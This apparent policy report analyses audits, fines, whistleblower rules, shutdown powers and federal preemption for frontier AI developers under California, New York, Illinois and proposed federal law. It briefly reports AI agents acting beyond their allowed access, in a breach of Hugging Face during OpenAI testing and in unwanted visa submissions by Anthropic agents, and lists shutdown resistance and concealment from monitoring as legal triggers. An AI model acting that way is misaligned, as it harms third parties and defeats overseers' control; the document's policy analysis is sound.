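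Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

Factories in the reformed group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This modest average effect came mainly from the heaviest polluters. The reduction matters because better audits would have limited value if they improved only the paperwork.

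The experiment was randomized, so it is strong evidence that the reforms as a whole caused the improvement. It can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, from central payment or from the repeated readings. A legislature that adopted only one of these could not count on the full effect.

### What carries over to a few AI developers

The Gujarat auditors' conflict of interest carries over most clearly to AI audits. Even without a bonus for a favorable report, a Gujarat auditor had a reason to write one, because she could expect the factory to hire someone else the next year if she reported the truth. The Illinois ban on result-based fees does not remove this incentive. The Act does not limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor or require it to explain why it replaced one. An auditor who reports a serious violation could therefore lose one of very few clients.

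Illinois could easily adopt central payment of auditors. According to Latham & Watkins, the state already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the Act. It could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditors itself. Developers would still fund the audits but would no longer control the payment.

Random assignment is harder with so few frontier AI developers. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, so an auditor who upset one would still have plenty of work. A frontier AI auditor might be assigned to the same developer again within a year or two, and might hope to sell it other services in between. The pool of auditors is also small. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. If only three firms qualified and two had conflicts of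 interest, only one could be assigned.

Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would help even if there were only three or four audit firms, because no firm would gain business by being known as lenient. Of the four plans, only Anthropic's mentions random assignment, and only as something agencies might do.

Repeated readings can also help check some parts of an audit. A second auditor can check whether the first read the test logs correctly, and a second evaluator can rerun a test if the developer has kept the same version of the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce official could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. In the earlier invented example of the ten simulated networks, another team could repeat the fifty attempts on each network and see whether the model still broke into seven.

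A factory's emissions have a true value that a second technician can measure, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe this way. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, and their disagreement would not prove that either was careless or biased. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore work for test results but not for the final judgement. Officials could at least reward evaluators for describing their methods well enough for others to repeat them.

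A government institute avoids the payment problem because the developer neither chooses nor pays it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued in June that private IVOs are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private IVOs may well hire experts and change their tests faster than a regulator, but the Gujarat auditors were also private, and they used their freedom to keep their clients happy. Philanthropy is another possible source of money. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promoted the IVO model, says it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. Donors might support a few specialist groups, but probably not yearly audits of every large developer.

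The FRONTIER Act would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. These reports would help Congress notice if the market was failing. Even with a shortage of auditors, it would be better to assign and pay the first ones centrally than to let each company pick its own and wait for such a report, because the few firms that enter the market now will set the norms for later ones.

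## Who should enforce these duties, and with what penalties

An auditor can report that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but someone else has to fine the company, sue it or stop the model. The companies and legislators in this dispute have suggested or adopted eight enforcement mechanisms. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, although a large damages award could cost a company more than a short suspension.

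| Mechanism | Where it exists, or who proposes it | What the company could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | The White House accord | Its reputation |
| Penalties for false statements | The three state laws; Anthropic | A fine for lying, however safe the model is |
| Fixed fines sought by an attorney general | The three state laws | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |
| Fines scaled to revenue | The EU's AI Act; Anthropic | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU; Anthropic gives no percentage |
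| Conditions on government purchase | OpenAI | Federal customers |
| Liability for harm | Existing state law; Anthropic and OpenAI oppose broad immunity | Damages, once harm has occurred |
| Suspension of releases | Anthropic; Demis Hassabis's plan, which Microsoft's leaders endorsed | Income from its next model |
| Orders to withdraw or shut down a model | The EU's AI Act; the AI Kill Switch Act; Anthropic, in extreme cases | Income from a model already in use |

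### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft was not among them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four commitments. Each company will:

1. monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems;
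2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are working as intended, so each company sets the standard it is judged against. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually give auditors firmer criteria to apply.

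Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company would break no law by ignoring the accord, but it might by falsely claiming to have complied, because California's SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk.

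On October 4, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the White House had released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton has since said that the public wants to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026)). Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days after it was created.

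Officials met the signatories on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor on time, but they may learn much less about what the auditor found, since the White House statement did not mention publishing the reports.

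### What the laws fine, and who can sue

All three state laws fine large developers for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false statement about safety or compliance, failing to report an incident, or not following their own frameworks. Illinois also fines them for not having the yearly audit.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), and Illinois has the same limits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can also fine a provider for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

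| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Who imposes or seeks it | Private suits under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | Only by employees, over retaliation |
| New York: amended RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | None |
| Illinois: SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | None |
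| EU: AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Department of Homeland Security, after a hearing | None |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation, but its other details about the bill match that draft. The sponsors reorganized the audits in July, so the figure may not apply to the bill they introduced.

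The state fines have two gaps. The first is that smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to *large* developers. A smaller developer that hid a serious incident would not face these fines. California could still use other laws against it, but SB 53 adds no penalty for smaller developers.

The second is the Illinois registration duty. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A year without registering could cost a company $365,000, plus any fees it owed.

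Legislators originally proposed much higher fines. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, a first fine could have reached $100 million. SB 53 started with a maximum fine of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

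New York's earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which the amended penalty section does not mention. New York Law Journal (2025) reports that Governor Hochul pressed for much lower penalties, and it calls the resulting stakes "modest".

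Anthropic wants fines to grow with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. OpenAI has not proposed an amount.

### When a fine is large enough

A fine deters a company that weighs only money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule:

> chance of punishment × size of fine > gain from the violation

Suppose two companies each skip their test on the ten simulated networks to release a model two weeks early, and each earns 1% more revenue during those two weeks. One has yearly revenue of $500 million, which is the states' threshold. The other has $47 billion, the annualized revenue that Anthropic reported, unaudited, in May 2026. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all the extra revenue is profit and that courts impose the maximum fine.

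| | Company with $500 million | Company with $47 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the early release | About $190,000 | About $18 million |
| Chance of punishment needed with a $1 million fine | 19% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Chance needed with a $3 million fine | 6% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Size of a 3% fine | $15 million | $1.41 billion |
| Chance needed with a 3% fine | 1.3% | 1.3% |

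A $1 million fine is about 17 hours of revenue for the smaller company and 11 minutes for the larger one. The fixed fine might therefore make the smaller company careful while barely affecting the larger one, which has more powerful models and many more users. The 3% fine deters both equally because it grows in proportion to the gain.

The attorney general could probably charge several violations at once. Skipping the test violates the framework, leaves the transparency report incomplete and makes any claim of compliance false. If a court counted these as three violations, California could collect at most $3 million. New York and Illinois could each collect up to $7 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two. The total of $17 million would still be slightly less than the larger company's gain, even if all three states were certain to win.

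These results depend on the assumption that the early release is worth 1% of two weeks' revenue. If it were worth 10%, a $1 million fine would not deter the smaller company either, and the 3% fine would need a 13% chance of punishment to deter. The EU also calculates its percentage from the preceding year's turnover, so a company growing as fast as Anthropic would pay less than 3% of its current revenue. However, a company preparing to sell shares has more to fear than the fine if it is publicly found to have lied about safety.

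### Whistleblowers, audits and the chance of punishment

For a company to pay a fine, someone has to notice the violation, the attorney general has to hear of it, and the state has to sue and win. If each step had an even chance, the company would pay about one time in eight. At those odds, a $1 million fine would not deter even the smaller company in the example.

Audits mainly raise the chance that someone notices a violation. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported at most about one in eight of the factories that exceeded the particulate limit. Better auditors could raise a small developer's risk of punishment well above 19%, the level needed for a $1 million fine to deter it, but they could not make a fixed fine of $1 million or $3 million large enough to deter the $47 billion company. Illinois would also have to raise its fines, especially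 since the fine for having no audit at all has the same limit.

Employees may know of a violation months before an auditor arrives. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. A regulator could have acted sooner if those employees had felt safe telling it what they knew.

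SB 53's new whistleblower rights, like those in Illinois, cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but they have weaker protection when they report a danger that breaks no law.

A covered employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report was one reason for the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The judge can order a temporary remedy such as reinstatement, which stays in force during an appeal, and must consider whether the case would frighten other employees into silence. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees. These rules make it much more practical for one person to sue a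 rich company.

Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois as going further than California because it requires this channel. California is stronger on remedies. The engrossed Illinois General Assembly text does not shift the burden of proof, fine companies for retaliation or let anyone sue under the Act, so a dismissed employee would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act.

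### Lawsuits and purchasing conditions

Private lawsuits do not depend on an attorney general's decision to act. The state laws create almost no new right to sue, but they leave existing liability law in place. The California and Illinois Acts state that complying with them does not relieve a developer of duties under other laws. New York's law lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

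Under Anthropic's federal proposal, compliance would give a company no immunity, no safe harbor and no presumption in its favor. A company that had completed every required report could still lose in court. OpenAI rejects only "blanket" safe harbors.

The Hugging Face breach has already led to a class action against OpenAI. According to Duball, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the suit in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law. A central question is whether a company can avoid responsibility because its agents acted on their own. Clayton, speaking for the administration, has said it cannot: "If your product does that, you are responsible." His view does not bind a court, but a similar ruling would give developers a reason to monitor their agents regardless of what their safety frameworks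 require.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". That uncertainty can make a company cautious, but it can also make the risk hard to price or insure. A victim may need years to prove that a particular model caused the harm and that its developer was careless.

Liability also stops deterring once the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Property damage of $1 billion, the legal threshold for a catastrophe, equals two years' revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If a judgment would already bankrupt the company, its owners lose no more when the damage is ten times greater.

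OpenAI's condition on federal purchasing would penalize developers through lost sales before anyone was hurt. It would matter most to companies with large government contracts and hardly at all to those that sell mainly to consumers.

### Enforcement so far

Of the three states, only California could have imposed a fine by now, because the other two laws are not yet in force. The best-known complaint under SB 53, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, was still only an allegation in February. The 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach have put public pressure on the company, but their demand does not penalize it.

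California's first anonymized incident report and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are due for publication in January. They may give some idea of how often problems are reported to the state, but they will not necessarily show how many violations it missed or chose not to pursue.

The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. That is a short time to complete a case, because the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine.

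The US government has acted more forcefully without needing a frontier AI statute, using a law written for other purposes. In June, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Officials have also relied on informal pressure. During testing between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again. Informal pressure is quicker than a lawsuit, but it depends on the company's cooperation and sets no rule for the next case.

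### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to put a shutdown power into law. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover systems that took computing worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices to develop. It would apply only if the operator also makes the system available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Operators would have to be able to stop a covered system, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely.

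The Homeland Security Department could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, but only if a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of four events would qualify:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
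- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- a loss of control.

The order would have to be proportionate, so the department might restrict some users instead of shutting down the whole system. The company would preserve the model's weights and warn its users where feasible, and the department would verify that the company had complied.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

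The higher fine would not necessarily make a very large company obey. A company with $47 billion in annual revenue takes in almost $129 million a day, more than six times the $20 million daily penalty. For the $500 million company, the same penalty is about two weeks' revenue for each day of disobedience. Against a very large company, the government would rely more on another clause of the bill, which lets the attorney general seek a court order, because executives who defied a judge would risk much more than a daily fine.

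The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach, which prompted much of the interest in the bill. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The possible gap is less surprising given the bill's timing. Lieu introduced it on July 23, but the printed draft is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

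The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Should anyone be able to block a model?

The best reason to let officials block a model is that some harms cannot be undone. A fine or damages award does not deter a company that mistakenly believes its model is safe. Even a company that suspects a problem may take the risk, because it keeps the profit if nothing goes wrong and can lose no more than it owns if something does. A block protects the public in both cases, if officials learn of the danger in time.

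Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also argue that control helps business. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compares control to brakes, which let cars go faster. He expects companies that can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets. This is a good argument for building the switch, but a weaker one for letting the government use it against the company's wishes.

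Delay does harm, especially when a model could help hospitals and utilities find weaknesses in their own systems. Officials may also block too much, because they would take the blame for a catastrophe they had allowed, while few people would notice the benefits lost through an unnecessary delay. Evaluators disagree about how dangerous models are, so some of these decisions would be wrong even if everyone acted honestly.

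Shutting down a model in use would be more disruptive than postponing a new one, because a hospital or power company may already depend on the existing model, while nobody yet depends on the new one. The Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems or earlier versions. But it only provides for shutting down models in use, not for postponing new ones. In the example of the ten simulated networks, the evaluator's finding that the unreleased model could break into seven would not be a covered incident, so the department would have to wait until the model was in use and something had gone wrong.

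The fear of political misuse is also reasonable. A government could favor one company over another or threaten a shutdown to obtain something unrelated to safety. The Kill Switch Act leaves room for this because it defines lost control broadly. The definition includes a system that changes operational rules without permission, which could be a minor fault or the start of a disaster. Court review and the requirement that the response be proportionate would restrain an administration, but a company could lose weeks of business before a judge ruled.

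However, the export controls in June showed that an administration can already block a model without a statute defining when it may do so, and refusing to pass one would leave that power in place. A good law could make it harder to misuse that power by stating the grounds for a block and requiring officials to publish their evidence. Congress would also have to restrict the use of export controls for blocking models, because otherwise the law would give officials a second way to do it.

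A short hold on a new release would meet more of these objections than the Kill Switch Act does. An agency could impose it after an outside evaluator reported a significant risk of catastrophe, and it would expire within days unless a court extended it. Anthropic's options include temporary orders that lapse similarly. A mistaken hold would still cost the developer money, but far less than an indefinite ban, and the agency would have to defend its evidence while the facts were fresh. The hold would have to begin before release, so the evaluator would need access to the finished model early enough to test it.

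## Whether a federal law should replace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act, the main bill on frontier AI in Congress, would let the US government order a temporary hold on a dangerous model. It would also preempt many of the rules in California, New York and Illinois, which means those states could no longer enforce them.

A federal *ceiling* sets the most that any state may require. If Congress passed a ceiling that required only published frameworks, Illinois could no longer require its yearly audit, and no federal audit would replace it. A federal *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed, so Illinois could keep its audit under a floor with the same requirement.

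### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish federalizing the laws from preempting them, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three.

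In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. But the audit and transparency duties would have expired with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the labor federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected to the preemption. The state legislators who asked Congress to remove the preemption clause included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

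### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

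| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

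The bill is stricter than the state laws in several respects. The U.S. House of Representatives text would make any theft of model weights or loss of control a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this definition, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

The maximum fine for breaking the transparency and audit rules is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. The fines would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which the state penalty clauses don't cover.

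The bill is weaker than California's law on false statements. It prohibits knowingly inaccurate statements only in transparency reports, whereas California's ban also covers misleading claims a company makes elsewhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. The bill has no whistleblower section, although the June draft included whistleblower protections.

**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an IVO that discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

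Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this power would cover unreleased models, and the Secretary could use it before an incident. Violations could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison.

The protection against political misuse is weaker. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a developer could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. Otherwise, it could only ask the Commerce Department for a hearing. The bill also defines an imminent risk as one "present or impending", which might describe any model dangerous enough to worry about.

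However, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop an administration from using export controls for that purpose if it admitted doing so.

### What the July bill would cancel, and when

Section 9(b) would forbid states from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. This bar is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. California's law on training data summaries, which Trahan's office had expected the June draft to displace, would probably survive because those summaries do not concern catastrophic risk.

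A judge would probably read the clause as covering the existing California, New York and Illinois laws, because it also forbids states to *enforce* such rules and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names those laws as its targets. A state could still argue that a duty already in force is not "new".

States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. The California and Illinois whistleblower sections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. A narrower federal compliance audit would replace Illinois's audit.

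The federal bill would leave some developers with no required audit. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over three years would count as large in all three states but not under the federal bill. It would no longer have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and no state could restore those duties. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

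State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules, although a later federal lawsuit over the same violations would suspend theirs. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), released in June by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, presents this role as a safeguard against relying on the federal government alone. That role would help if an administration neglected enforcement, but the states could enforce only the rules Congress had written.

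Timing is a more immediate problem. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), pointed out that preemption would begin at once while the market for independent verifiers would take years to develop, and the bill's deadlines support his point.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | States lose their rules in the three areas; federal transparency reports begin |
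| 6 months | Deadline for the Commerce Department to open a channel for incident reports and issue its main rules |
| 1 year | Deadline for large developers to publish frameworks, hire compliance auditors and register |
| 1 year after Commerce licenses the first IVO able to take on a client | Deadline for very large developers to retain an IVO |

For up to a year, companies could therefore depart from their published frameworks without breaking either California's law or the federal one. Compliance audits would be less affected, because if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, federal audits would begin in early 2028, at about the same time as those in Illinois.

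### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a rewritten bill that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. They describe recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement". If the bill uses that definition, a company whose staff still direct the research might say it has nothing to report, even if its models do most of the work.

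The text would also have to specify how to compare two laws. The Illinois audit covers more duties than the July bill's compliance audit, but the federal auditor could question staff and inspect systems. A court that compared the audits as a whole might keep either one. If it compared them feature by feature, developers would have to meet the stricter requirement for each feature. The simplest solution would be to let one audit count for both laws if it covered everything either required.

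A floor gives companies little of what they want from preemption. It leaves stricter state rules in place, and weaker ones add little work for a company that already meets the federal rule. This may explain why Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. When he introduced the July bill, he said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", and his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presented a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan may go ahead without him.

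### The new Congress and rival bills

*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September, and wanted to add language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach. Obernolte later hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December.

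The November elections made a federal floor more likely. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, has said that he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. According to Broadband Breakfast, he is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a floor. But in December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard".

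Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another proposal in November. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had proposed a bill in March that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech.

The Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. They would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and they have neither the 290 House seats nor the 67 Senate seats that would take. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate at a December 1 panel both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. An industry representative on the panel expected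 some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

### The administration's campaign and Utah's HB 286

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, Trump tried to restrain the states through executive action. That December he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws.

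The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. Its director, Butler (2025), wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an executive order alone certainly could not block state regulation. An order does not repeal a state law, but pressure can still change what states do. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI.

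The administration's opposition extended even to HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill used the same compute threshold as California and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

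Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on February 12, a White House office told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. According to Keith, Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back next session.

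The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, though there are other possible causes. It also weakens the claim that the administration objects mainly to conflicting rules, because the core of HB 286 closely resembled a law that the largest developers already had to follow. The White House also had no federal replacement to offer, since it didn't even publish its legislative framework until five weeks later.

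Under Section 9(b) of the July bill, Utah could not enforce HB 286's requirements for safety plans and incident reports. It could keep the requirement for a child protection plan and probably the right to sue. Under Trahan's federal floor, the federal deadline would override Utah's 15-day deadline if it stayed at 72 hours, but Utah could add stronger duties, such as the compulsory audit its legislators are now considering.

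### Where the developers stand

The companies support a national standard, but its effect on the Illinois audit could vary widely depending on what they would put in the audit's place.

| Developer | Position on state and federal rules | What its preferred plan offers instead of the Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would accept preemption only by a federal regime at least as strong as its own proposal, and then only narrowly | Outside evaluation of risk, with self-certified compliance |
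| OpenAI | Wants a national standard that displaces state rules on the same risks | A yearly compliance audit |
| Google | Proposes one national regulator, but says it has supported state laws requiring frameworks | A confidential process audit, possibly voluntary |
| Microsoft | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban in 2025; its chief scientist disagreed with the ban | Testing by an industry-funded body, under the plan its leaders endorsed |
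| Meta | Objects to a fixed wait before release, whoever imposes it | Review by the company's own directors |

Anthropic's condition protects the states the most, and the July bill does not fully meet it. A developer that spent $2 billion a year on AI research would need an outside evaluator under Anthropic's proposal, but its three-year spending would be too low to require an IVO under the bill. Anthropic's proposal has no compliance audit either, so a federal law could match the proposal and still cancel Illinois's audit, unless Congress preempted only the duties it had replaced.

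OpenAI would keep the audit under federal law. The July bill is close to OpenAI's plan because both leave child protection to the states. Google's and Meta's positions are less clear on whether federal law should replace state laws. A national regulator could work alongside state laws or replace them, and Mark Zuckerberg's objection to a fixed review period leaves unclear who should write the other rules.

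### One rulebook or several

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA expects because it assumes that companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 were enacted in 2025 alone, so it is of very little use for judging the cost of three frontier laws that share most of their definitions.

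A company can comply with all three today by following the strictest rule on each subject. For example, if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day limit. The frontier laws do not contradict each other in the way some online safety laws do. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said at the December panel that some of those laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

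State audit laws could become more expensive to comply with as more states pass them. New York's proposed audit bill would eventually require verifiers to be accredited by the state. If ten states did the same, a developer might need ten audits of the same framework, and the few qualified auditors would spend their time repeating each other's work. That is a good reason for a common audit standard, which OpenAI wants, but Congress could require states to accept a single audit without taking away their right to require one.

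OpenAI's point that states lack classified information is a stronger argument, but only against letting each state judge the danger for itself. A state evaluator might not know which methods foreign weapons programs use, and publishing the wrong test could help an attacker. Fiefia accepts some of this, although he wrote a state bill on frontier AI. He said at the panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety.

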